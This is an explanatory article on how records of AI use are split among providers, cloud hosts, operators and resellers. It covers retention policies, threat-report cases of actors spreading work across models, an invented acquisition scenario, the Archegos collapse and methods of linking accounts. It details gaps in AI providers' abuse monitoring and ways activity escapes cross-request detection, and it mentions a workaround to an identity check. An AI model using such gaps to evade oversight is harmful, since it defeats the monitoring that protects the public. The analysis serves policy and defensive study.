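# Fragmented visibility across AI providers, operators and regulators

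## Who can see what when AI work is spread over several services

Fragmented visibility occurs when several organisations each hold part of the record of someone's activity, but none holds enough to understand the activity as a whole. It arises in artificial intelligence because people and companies seldom get all their AI from one supplier. A firm may pay one company for a chat assistant, use another company's model through its cloud computing contract, and unknowingly use a third company's model inside software it bought for a different purpose. Each supplier keeps its own logs, deletes them on its own schedule, and doesn't see the others' logs unless someone arranges access.

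Spreading AI work over several services is usually harmless, and many customers insist on it. It becomes a problem when a pattern worth noticing is visible only in the combined records. For example, a company might buy up a market one small competitor at a time, using one AI service to value a target and another to draft the contract. Someone who saw all the records together could recognize the pattern. Whether anyone can do so depends on who holds which records and for how long, and the AI companies' own documents are fairly specific about this.

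### Providers, operators, hosts and resellers

A party is the person, company, state body or AI agent whose activity runs across the services. A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops an AI model and offers access to it. An operator builds a product on a provider's model and serves its own users. Snap, for example, runs Snapchat's chatbot on OpenAI's technology. The difference matters because a provider may have no contact with the people who use an operator's product, as the Center for American Progress pointed out in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024).

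A cloud host is a company that runs a provider's model on its own machines for customers. A reseller buys access to a model from the provider and sells it to end users. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone, without the developer seeing that use. Companies often hold more than one of these roles. For example, Google develops the Gemini models and also hosts Anthropic's Claude models for its cloud customers. An observer's partial view is the portion of a party's activity that appears in that observer's records.

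The most obvious way to divide work is by provider, for example by using one company's model for valuations and another's for contract drafts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors, too, may use different models at different points in their work.

Work can also be split across deployments, the channels through which a model reaches its users. A firm can use the same Claude model through Anthropic's website, Amazon's cloud and a coding tool. Different organisations then hold the logs, even though the model has only one provider.

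Work divided by country is the hardest to see from outside. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's customers set retention rules separately for each region. Microsoft keeps a separate store of prompts for abuse review in each geography, and only staff in the European Economic Area may read prompts from deployments there. An OpenAI customer that wants its data stored in Canada or Japan must first get approval for one of two arrangements that keep customer content out of the ordinary abuse logs. A subsidiary that moves its storage abroad for legitimate legal reasons therefore becomes harder for OpenAI's investigators to follow.

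### The access routes

Four records matter on every route: the prompts and answers, the customer's identity, the payment, and the outcome, meaning what the party went on to do.

A provider has the fullest view of any party when someone opens an account directly on its website, because it holds the conversations, login details and billing record. Under the consumer terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users can delete a chat at any time, and the company removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. But the provider doesn't see the outcome of the work. It may hold a draft offer to buy a company, for example, and never learn whether the owner signed.

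A programming interface, usually called an API, lets a customer's own software send prompts to the provider. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days unless the law or a need to protect someone from harm requires longer. Some features keep data longer, such as stored conversations, which remain until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists an exception for content that its classifiers (automated systems that score text for signs of prohibited use) flag as a violation. The company keeps flagged content for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Anthropic knows which business holds the account, but often not which of the business's employees or customers wrote the prompt.

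Business customers can also negotiate zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after returning the response. There are exceptions. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may still store data where the law requires it or where it needs the data to combat misuse, and OpenAI still retains images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also continues to log changes to an organisation's users, projects and access keys. A provider therefore still knows who a zero-retention customer is and, through billing, what it pays, but has almost no record of what it asked. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for policing their own users.

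Cloud hosts differ widely, so knowing that a model is used "through the cloud" reveals little about who can see the prompts. Amazon's Bedrock service stores no prompts for older Claude models such as Opus 4.8. For the stronger Claude Fable models, Amazon retains all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may review traffic that a classifier has flagged. For most OpenAI models, it retains only the flagged traffic. In each case, the retained content does not go to the model's developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. This policy is recent. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts to Anthropic for 30 days of retention with human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. AWS now lists that setting as a legacy option that shares nothing.

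Microsoft's cloud catalogue offers models under two opposite arrangements. Microsoft runs everything for the models it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's, and makes no prompts available to the model's developer. For Claude, Anthropic runs the service, while Microsoft sells it, takes payment through its marketplace and manages the customer's identity. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems waits for Anthropic's reviewers, and the classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's systems.

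Google falls somewhere in between. For ordinary Gemini models, Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, though customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. It logs every prompt and response to the Claude Fable models and to OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days, and it requires users of Fable 5 to share that data with Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the retained data as staying in Google's environment. Anthropic's automated tools probably examine the logs inside Google's systems, which would reconcile the two accounts, but neither company says so plainly. If OpenAI has approved zero retention for a project, Google leaves the prompts out of its logs. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, it then records only operational and billing data such as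 token counts, which measure how much text was processed.

A developer can learn a little about a cloud host's customers in other ways. Anthropic requires new customers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to fill in a form describing their intended use before their first request, but AWS waives the form for anyone who uses one of its endpoints, the network addresses to which software sends requests.

When someone uses an operator's application, the provider can usually identify the operator but sees little about the user. DuckDuckGo, which offers several companies' models in an anonymous chat service, forwards requests as its own, and its contracts require the providers to delete prompts immediately, with limited exceptions. According to Zed's *AI Privacy*, the code editor does not keep users' prompts by default and has zero-retention agreements with its model providers for most models. In such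 cases, hardly anyone but the user still has the text an hour later. Operators can attach a code representing the end user to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends this but does not require it, and recommends first hashing the user's name or email address, which converts it into a meaningless string. The provider can then tell that two requests from the same application came from the same person, but not who that person is.

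Complaints made to an operator can also never reach the AI provider. In 2024, Snapchat received users' reports of bad answers from its chatbot, and the Center for American Progress found that OpenAI did not require operators to forward such reports. But an operator sometimes knows the outcome when no provider does. For example, a law firm that offers its clients a drafting tool will generally hear how their cases ended.

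OpenRouter, a reseller that gives customers access to many providers' models through one account, does not store prompts by default but records the length and timing of every request. Customers cannot have these logs deleted, and each provider applies its own retention policy to the data it receives. The gateway company Vercel forwards an opaque user code to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If the gateway switches providers mid-request, it sends the new provider the same code, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. Two rival providers may therefore hold matching codes for one person without knowing that the codes match.

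A party that downloads an open-weight model and hosts it itself creates no record at any AI company. If it rents the servers, the rental firm has an account name and an invoice. A cloud host can also run the open-weight model as a ready-made service, and Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for this service.

| Route | Prompts and answers | Customer's identity | Payment record | Outcome in the world |
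|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Provider; gone within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Provider | Provider | The party and whoever it deals with |
| Programming interface | Provider, usually up to 30 days; almost nothing under zero retention; Anthropic keeps flagged content up to 2 years | Provider knows the business, often not the individual | Provider | The party and whoever it deals with |
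| Cloud host runs the model | Host, from zero to 30 days for other companies' models; the developer often gets nothing | Host | Host | The party; the host has no view of it |
| Cloud host sells, provider runs (Claude on Microsoft's cloud) | Provider | Host; the provider has identifiers | Host bills; the provider has usage and billing data | The party and whoever it deals with |
| Operator's application | Operator, on its own terms; provider for up to 30 days or not at all | Operator; the provider may get a hashed code | User pays operator, operator pays provider | Sometimes the operator |
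| Reseller | The provider behind it, on that provider's terms; the reseller may keep only lengths and timings | Reseller | Reseller | The party and whoever it deals with |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The party alone | The party; a server-rental firm if there is one | Hardware seller or rental firm | The party and whoever it deals with |

Payment records last longest, because tax and accounting rules generally require a business to keep its invoices for years, whatever it has promised about deleting prompts. An investigator who arrives late will often be able to find out how much a customer spent on a particular model in a given month, but not what the customer used it for.

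### Who keeps the logs of the strongest models

During 2026 the leading companies argued in public about whether zero retention was still safe to offer. Anthropic moved first, requiring at least 30 days of retention on every platform from June 9 for what it calls Covered Models, the Fable and Mythos families, whose abilities it considers a substantial step up in risk. Its reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an example Anthropic gave, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A system that judges each request alone and then discards it cannot detect the pattern.

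OpenAI agreed on the problem but proposed a different solution. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks across related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but do not see the text, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had predicted that its own data log requirement would be unpopular and might cost it business, especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

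Anthropic has since moved much closer to its rival's approach. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let a business keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that alerts go straight to the customer and that Anthropic's employees don't need to review anything. The company planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. For AWS customers, this arrangement runs to December 31, 2026.

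Both designs help against a stolen password or a rogue employee, where the customer is the victim and wants to know. They help much less when the customer itself is the concern, because the full alert then goes to the people whose conduct prompted it. For such cases, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a specific customer where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity, and its reviewers may then read flagged content, but it must tell the customer in writing beforehand.

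### Why a slow gathering of power is harder to see than misuse

Cumulative power concentration is the growth of one party's control over a market, a public institution or a piece of infrastructure through many steps, each acceptable when judged alone. Ordinary misuse can also be split into fragments, but those fragments look different.

Axios quoted an example of fragmented misuse that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters: someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A trained analyst or a classifier recognises a break-in from those pieces because break-ins have known stages and few innocent people go through all of them. Buying a company also has known stages, but thousands of firms go through them every year with help from lawyers, bankers and now AI models. A request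 to value a small software business looks the same whether it is the buyer's first purchase or its twelfth, and no single step breaks a rule, so no observer has a reason to raise an alarm.

Anthropic's new safeguards scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Those are sensible priorities, but a merger model in a spreadsheet resembles none of them. Anthropic can keep flagged content for two years but normally deletes unflagged API content within 30 days, so the harmless-looking steps in a slow accumulation are the first to disappear. Even a provider that kept everything couldn't tell from its logs how large the market is or how much of it the customer already owns.

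Competition authorities exist to watch for this, so the responsibility does not fall entirely on AI companies. But authorities work from filings and complaints, and they have no access to the prompts in which a buyer may explain what the purchases are for.

Using several services is also very weak evidence of wrongdoing, because most of it is ordinary purchasing. A company picks one model for code and another for translation, keeps a backup supplier, or follows a client's instructions about where data may be stored. Gateways such as Vercel's switch between providers automatically, so a customer may not know which one answered. Some firms also want to protect themselves from providers. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) warns that a provider could link the prompts of many employees at one firm, learn more about the firm than any of those employees knows,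 and use that knowledge to compete with it. The paper concedes that nobody outside the labs can tell whether this happens. The protections it mentions include private clouds and open-weight models. A cautious business with nothing to hide might well choose both, and each puts records where a provider can't see them.

### An invented example

A hypothetical holding company sets out to buy regional firms that maintain the software of electricity grids. Over three years it buys 12 of them, about one a quarter, at $40 million each and $480 million in all. It makes each purchase through a separate subsidiary, with four subsidiaries in each of three countries. The company uses provider A to value its targets, with a separate API account for each subsidiary. It negotiates with the help of provider B's model, which it reaches through a cloud host that keeps prompts for 30 days and shares none of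 them with B. It drafts its submissions to regulators in a lobbying firm's application, which runs on provider C's model. It coordinates the whole campaign with an open-weight model on its own servers. At the end it has 45% of the market for this work across the three countries. Reasonable people, including competition lawyers, could disagree about whether that share is too large, but the utilities that depend on these firms would want someone to consider the question.

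Provider A has 12 customers with different names, and each asked once for help valuing a software firm. A keeps logs for 30 days and the purchases are three months apart, so on most days the logs contain one valuation or none. If the subsidiaries have negotiated zero retention, A has only account details and invoices.

The cloud host keeps the negotiating drafts for up to 30 days, along with the names on the accounts. If the parent company pays all the bills, the host's billing staff could link the subsidiaries in an afternoon, but their work gives them no reason to try. Provider B receives its share of the host's revenue but has none of the text.

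The lobbying firm knows more than any of the AI companies because it has the client's real name, reads the submissions and hears what the regulators decide. It also owes the client confidentiality and earns its fee by helping the deals get approved. Provider C sees a lobbying firm doing lobbying work, and perhaps a hashed code for each user.

The holding company runs the open-weight model on its own machines. Its prompts to that model contain the target list, the order of the purchases and the running tally of market share, but the model's developer has no record that the company exists.

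Outside the AI industry, each seller knows about one sale, and each utility knows that its maintenance contractor has a new owner. A competition authority that searches its own country's company register can find four of the 12 purchases if it checks who owns the subsidiaries.

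## Recorded cases of activity divided among observers

The holding company is invented, but AI companies have caught real parties dividing their work among several services. Most public information about these cases comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on accounts they have banned. The cases involve propaganda, fraud, surveillance and the copying of AI models. None involves a firm buying up its competitors, but they show what investigators could learn from one company's logs and where the missing information was found.

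### Work divided between models

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more and more of the people it banned appeared to use several companies' models. One example was a Russian operation it calls Stop News, which published pro-Russian material for African audiences and was apparently the work of a marketing company. The operators had ChatGPT write a video script, cut it into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into an instruction for a video generator. OpenAI found the finished videos on YouTube and TikTok and matched their images to the instructions, but never learned which company's model had made the videos. That company presumably received a series of short scene descriptions, with little to show that they belonged to a propaganda campaign.

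Another group, working in Chinese, used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. The group also asked ChatGPT how to automate the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. Someone had registered one of the ChatGPT accounts with an email address that, according to outside researchers, had sent phishing messages. OpenAI could not tell whether the group ever used DeepSeek this way.

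Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) put the finding more strongly, reporting that adversaries typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out their schemes with other models. OpenAI's evidence is better for the planning than for what came after, because OpenAI saw people prepare to use other models but mostly couldn't see what they did next.

Two AI companies sometimes find the same actor independently. In 2024, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called A2Z. Anthropic exposed an influence operation in early 2025, and OpenAI recognised from Anthropic's published report that the same actor was behind both. Until then, each company had closed its case after seeing only part of the activity. OpenAI had already acknowledged in June 2025 that it was only one part of the AI world and that reports from Google and Anthropic helped complete the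 picture. But publishing reports is a slow way to share findings, and it works only if the first company includes enough detail for the second to recognise its own customer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that the company found after OpenAI privately warned it about a returning offender on OpenAI's platform. The account produced political posts for Kenya in batches of 50, written to look like ordinary people's spontaneous opinions. Some praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user had also applied the same template to advertising for Kenyan shops. Anthropic credits the tip for the discovery, so its own systems had probably not flagged the account. The company still doesn't know who was behind it.

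An observer can also hold a large part of the record and see nothing wrong in it. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The messages were sent in the names of more than 4,700 invented people to at least 25,000 real ones, and the studio had told the real people they were talking to humans. Another company's model suggested replies for the studio's paid staff, and an image model made the pictures. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and Anthropic probably learned the rest from the developers' documentation.

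### A campaign that went ahead after a refusal

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The six-part plan included complaints from invented foreign residents, posts about the cost of living and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused to advise on it, and the user stopped responding. If the user had not returned, OpenAI would have had a record of the refused request but not of what followed.

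At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report described five of the six parts of the plan as now under way and named a hashtag that the operators had launched, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the phrase and found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October onwards, alongside cartoons on the same themes. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. Few people had seen it; the YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so those platforms held another part of the record.

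The user's other status reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. OpenAI learned about the effort only because someone involved in it used OpenAI's model to improve their writing.

It is unclear how much of the user's account is true. The user described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and OpenAI had found a site with that name in 2024. Other claims concerned private messages, abusive complaints to platforms or visits by plain-clothes officers, and OpenAI cannot prove or disprove all of them. People who write status reports for their superiors also have reason to exaggerate. But one report recorded that fewer than 150 of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received more than 300 shares or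 comments, a poor result that someone exaggerating would be unlikely to invent.

### Copied outputs and resold access

The largest case by volume is a competitor's alleged distillation of Claude. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of covertly distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. At that campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

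A single provider received all of this traffic, but the pattern was still hard to see one request at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Many honest customers might write that, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are suspicious. Noticing this requires comparing the accounts. Anthropic traced the February campaigns to particular companies through network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It has since shared technical indicators with other labs and cloud companies.

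A campaign that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu, another Chinese developer, divided the work between providers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers gave a set of hacking exercises to another American lab's best model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. The other lab could see its model solving exercises, but the grading that Anthropic could see was more revealing, because a grader has to be given the other model's answers.

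Moonshot and DeepSeek sent Anthropic the work of people who had never chosen its model. Anthropic found that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer thought only Moonshot could read the request, but Anthropic could read it too, though it had no account in the customer's name. Anyone except Moonshot who relied on contracts to work out who held which records would have been wrong.

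Resellers cause a related problem because many unrelated people can use one account. Anthropic investigated an account that served more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox virus. Anthropic could learn little about the customer from the account details, but the application described a state-associated laboratory. Anthropic couldn't see what the same customer might have asked other companies' models, and the reseller may not have known either.

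A larger intermediary served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It reached Claude through a zero-retention service. In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering a virus, and that single alert led investigators to the platform. The platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention service, where they referred to the scientists as their customers. The platform sent some requests to a competitor's model, so the competitor held records that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the affected labs and the authorities, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

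### How much the threat reports can prove

These accounts come from companies describing their own successes, and the quality of the evidence varies. The Takaichi case is among the stronger ones because outsiders can look for the hashtag and the cartoons themselves, whereas they cannot check Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges. Anthropic told two US senators in a June letter that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September figure is five times as large for a period about twice as long, yet Anthropic mentions far fewer accounts with it, nearly 5,000 in one group and an unstated number in a second. Both counts could be right if the traffic grew quickly or if Anthropic later found more of it.

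Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because Alibaba is a competitor and Anthropic used the February cases to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). None of this makes the accusation false, but it would be a mistake to treat the figure as an auditor's finding.

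Companies sometimes decline to claim that two operations are linked. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account that posted a cartoon made with ChatGPT and had also shared images of the Philippine president. Accounts from an operation OpenAI exposed in 2025 had posted the same images. OpenAI judged the overlap too weak to prove that the two operations were connected.

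How often parties divide their work in this way is unknown. OpenAI reported on over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but it chooses which cases to publish, and it called its findings on Chinese government users a limited snapshot. Anthropic says its cases aren't typical misuse because it picked the most notable and novel ones. It gives one figure from a broader search, which covered 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Readers can't tell how many users that search covered or how many it missed.

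The cases also over-represent parties who were careless about where they described their operations. OpenAI learned what happened to the Takaichi plan from a status report, and Anthropic learned about the scientists' platform from the programming sessions of the platform's developers. In both cases, the party had described the whole operation to a company that otherwise saw only part of it. A party that keeps such descriptions elsewhere would appear in these reports less often, or never.

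The OpenAI and Anthropic reports contain no case of a lawful-looking concentration of power spread across AI providers, but two cases come close in different ways. In the first, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform greatly increased one institution's power, and it runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down. But its design deliberately bypassed a legal requirement for court orders, so it hardly looked lawful. In the second, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to request price quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents. Anthropic calls such activity particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. The purpose became clear from briefings in which the manager explained to a director how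 the purchases would get around European trade controls.

The lack of a closer case is only weak evidence that such concentration is not happening. Investigators at AI companies look for breaches of their usage policies. Buying 12 software firms does not breach those policies, so provider A in the invented example would have nothing to publish.

### Archegos and its banks

A much better documented case, with court records and official inquiries, comes from finance, where separate firms each held part of one client's position. Archegos Capital Management was a New York family office, a firm that invests a single family's money, and it was run for Bill Hwang's family. Family offices don't have to register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as investment advisers. Hwang built most of his positions through total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client if a share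 rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The client also pays a financing fee and puts up only a fraction of the shares' value as security. The bank normally buys the shares to protect itself, so it appears as their owner. US investors must generally disclose a stake of more than 5% in a listed company, but Archegos's swaps did not count towards that threshold.

Each bank saw its own contracts with Archegos and knew that the firm dealt with other banks, but not what it held there. According to the SEC, Archegos grew from about $1.5 billion of capital and $10 billion of positions in March 2020 to more than $36 billion of capital and $160 billion of positions at its peak a year later. Much of the money was in a few media and technology companies. Archegos's buying helped push up their share prices, and the gains gave it more capital to buy with.

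Archegos's banks learned the total size of its positions when prices fell. The media company ViacomCBS, one of its main holdings, announced a sale of new shares on March 22, 2021, and its share price dropped sharply. Three days later, Archegos told its banks on a joint call that it had $120 billion of positions, $70 billion on rising prices and $50 billion on falling ones, against $9 billion to $10 billion of its own capital. It asked them to hold off selling. Not all of them agreed, and the banks that sold quickly did best. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley $911 million and UBS $861 million. Including smaller losses at other banks, the total exceeded $10 billion.

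The inquiries found causes besides the missing total. Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss, which reported in July 2021 that the bank's own records contained plenty of warning. Archegos repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits, and the bank had agreed to hold security of only about 7.5% on Archegos's swaps. The bank earned roughly $17.5 million from Archegos in 2020. Paul, Weiss blamed a failure of management and controls and found no fraud by the bank's staff. In 2023, the US Federal Reserve fined the bank's new owner, UBS, $268.5 million over Credit Suisse's failings, and the Bank of England's supervisory arm imposed a further £87 million fine.

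Banks had also asked Archegos what it held elsewhere, and prosecutors showed that it had lied to them. A New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in July 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. A customer with something to hide could similarly lie to an AI provider that asks which other models the customer uses and for what.

Regulators could have seen more of Archegos's growth than they did, because European banks were already reporting their swaps to official databases. The European Securities and Markets Authority used those reports in a 2022 study to reconstruct part of that growth. In the United States, comparable reporting of swaps on individual shares began only in November 2021, although the rules requiring it predated the collapse.

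The most direct response was the SEC's proposed Rule 10B-1, published in December 2021. It would have required anyone with a large position in such swaps to disclose it publicly by the end of the next business day. For swaps on shares, one trigger was a position worth $300 million. Banks and funds objected that publication would expose their trading strategies and make hedging more expensive, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

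The rules it did adopt are narrower. In June 2023 it explicitly banned fraud and manipulation in these swaps. In October 2023 it shortened the disclosure deadline from ten days to five business days for investors who hold more than 5% of a company and may seek to influence it. It also made clear that these investors must list cash-settled swaps in their filings. An investor who holds only such swaps and does not seek control generally still does not have to file. In December 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, issued guidelines telling banks to learn more about their clients' overall borrowing and concentration before dealing with them.

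The $300 million trigger would have applied to a party's total position, however many banks it used. A similar rule for company purchases would apply to the hypothetical holding company at its eighth $40 million deal, which would bring its spending to $320 million. Without such a rule, little would force the company to disclose its total spending. Archegos had to reveal its positions because it could not meet its banks' demands for money, and a holding company whose acquisitions are profitable may never face such a demand.

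## Linking records that belong to the same party

Even with every company's records in one database, exposing the holding company would require someone to pick out its 12 subsidiaries from millions of other customers and establish that they belong together. This step, called linkage, gets less attention than sharing does. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, information sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that a service unable to link identities cannot reliably tell harmful work split across identities from ordinary use without blocking many honest users.

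Record linkage can miss a real connection or produce a false match, which joins the records of unrelated parties. How these errors arise depends on the kind of identifier used.

### Account and payment details

Account details are the cheapest way to link records because companies already have them, so the main extra cost is analysts' time. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies routinely collect names, billing addresses, card data, network addresses, access times, device identifiers and language settings. Anthropic used such details to trace the February distillation campaigns, but all the accounts involved were on its own service. To link records across their services, two companies would need to hold the same details from the same period, and a customer can easily use a new email address for each service.

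Matching records by network address often produces false matches, because a university, a shared office or a virtual private network (VPN) can put thousands of strangers behind one address. The method shuts nobody out of a service, but it is unfair to people who use a VPN for safety, such as journalists, because it may group them with the VPN's other users.

A payment card is usually better evidence because somebody has to pay the bill. But a business can get a separate virtual card for each subsidiary within minutes. Payment processors also often replace card numbers with codes that differ by merchant, so two AI providers may hold different codes for the same card. Conversely, if an advertising agency pays for 30 clients' accounts with one card, the clients can look like a single party. People on free plans leave no payment record, and people without an accepted card can't buy a paid plan.

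### Company numbers and owners

A company registration number is easy to check and rarely ambiguous. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, its address and a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. But every subsidiary has its own number. A matching number can show that a customer of provider A and a customer of the cloud host are the same subsidiary, but it can't link that subsidiary to the other 11. Private individuals and informal groups have no registration number.

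The beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, is a more promising link. US banks must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, directly or indirectly, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. If the founder of the holding company owns 60% of it, the same name will appear behind all 12 subsidiaries. But if five partners own 20% each, none reaches the threshold, and the bank records only the person who runs each subsidiary, which could mean 12 different names. Beneficial ownership records can also produce false matches, because some professional directors sit on the boards of hundreds of unrelated companies.

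Tracing parent companies instead of people would deal with the five partners. Anthropic already has a similar rule, adopted because companies from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, were buying access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. But the rule concerns who may buy. To group its permitted customers by parent, a provider would have to research who owns each of them.

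Official ownership registers could make that research much cheaper, but their coverage is patchy. Britain's Companies House publishes the names of people who hold more than 25% of a company, and anyone can search them for free. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that opening such registers to the public violated owners' privacy, so in much of the EU a searcher must now show a legitimate interest. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its register, which was never public. A group with subsidiaries in several countries may therefore face different rules in each.

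### Verified people and AI agents

Some providers now check a customer's passport or other photo identification. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced checks that organisations must pass before they can use its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", which a specialist firm, Persona, carries out. Someone verifying a company needs its registration number as well as their own identity document. Anthropic has not disclosed how many users will face a check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

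These checks take the customer a few minutes, and the provider pays a vendor's fee. They exclude people whose only identification is expired, digital or a temporary paper licence, and OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list. They also fail for some people with valid documents. In *Organization could not be verified*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that the system locked after two attempts with a valid ID. Another got through by inviting a second account into the organisation and verifying with that. A few forum posts can't show how common such failures are. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result, although customers who fail keep the access they already have.

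OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a fraudster to open dozens of accounts. But a corporate group that had to verify 12 subsidiaries would need 12 employees to do it, and OpenAI would have 12 names where it might have had one.

Verified identity is probably the strongest link between a person and an account, but providers may not be allowed to use it to compare customers. Anthropic promises to use identity data only to confirm who someone is, and to share it only with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law requires. A vendor that served several providers could in principle recognise the same face at each. The US Government Accountability Office has warned about the concentration of identity data in such firms, as ID Tech Wire noted.

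AI agents have no generally accepted identifier. Sumsub (2026), an identity-checking company, sells a system that ties each agent to a verified person and can require a live check of that person when the agent attempts something sensitive, such as approving a large invoice. But if the identifier points to the employee who started the agent, one firm's work will still look like the work of many people. Every service the agent uses would also have to record the same identifier, and requiring one would exclude hobbyists who run unregistered agents on their own machines.

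Detecting an agent proves little by itself. In a survey by Regula, another identity company, 44% of cryptocurrency firms had seen AI or automation among customers going through identity checks, compared with 31% of firms in other sectors. But a Regula executive pointed out that an agent may be acting legitimately for a customer, according to Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction*.

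### Customer checks at banks and cloud companies

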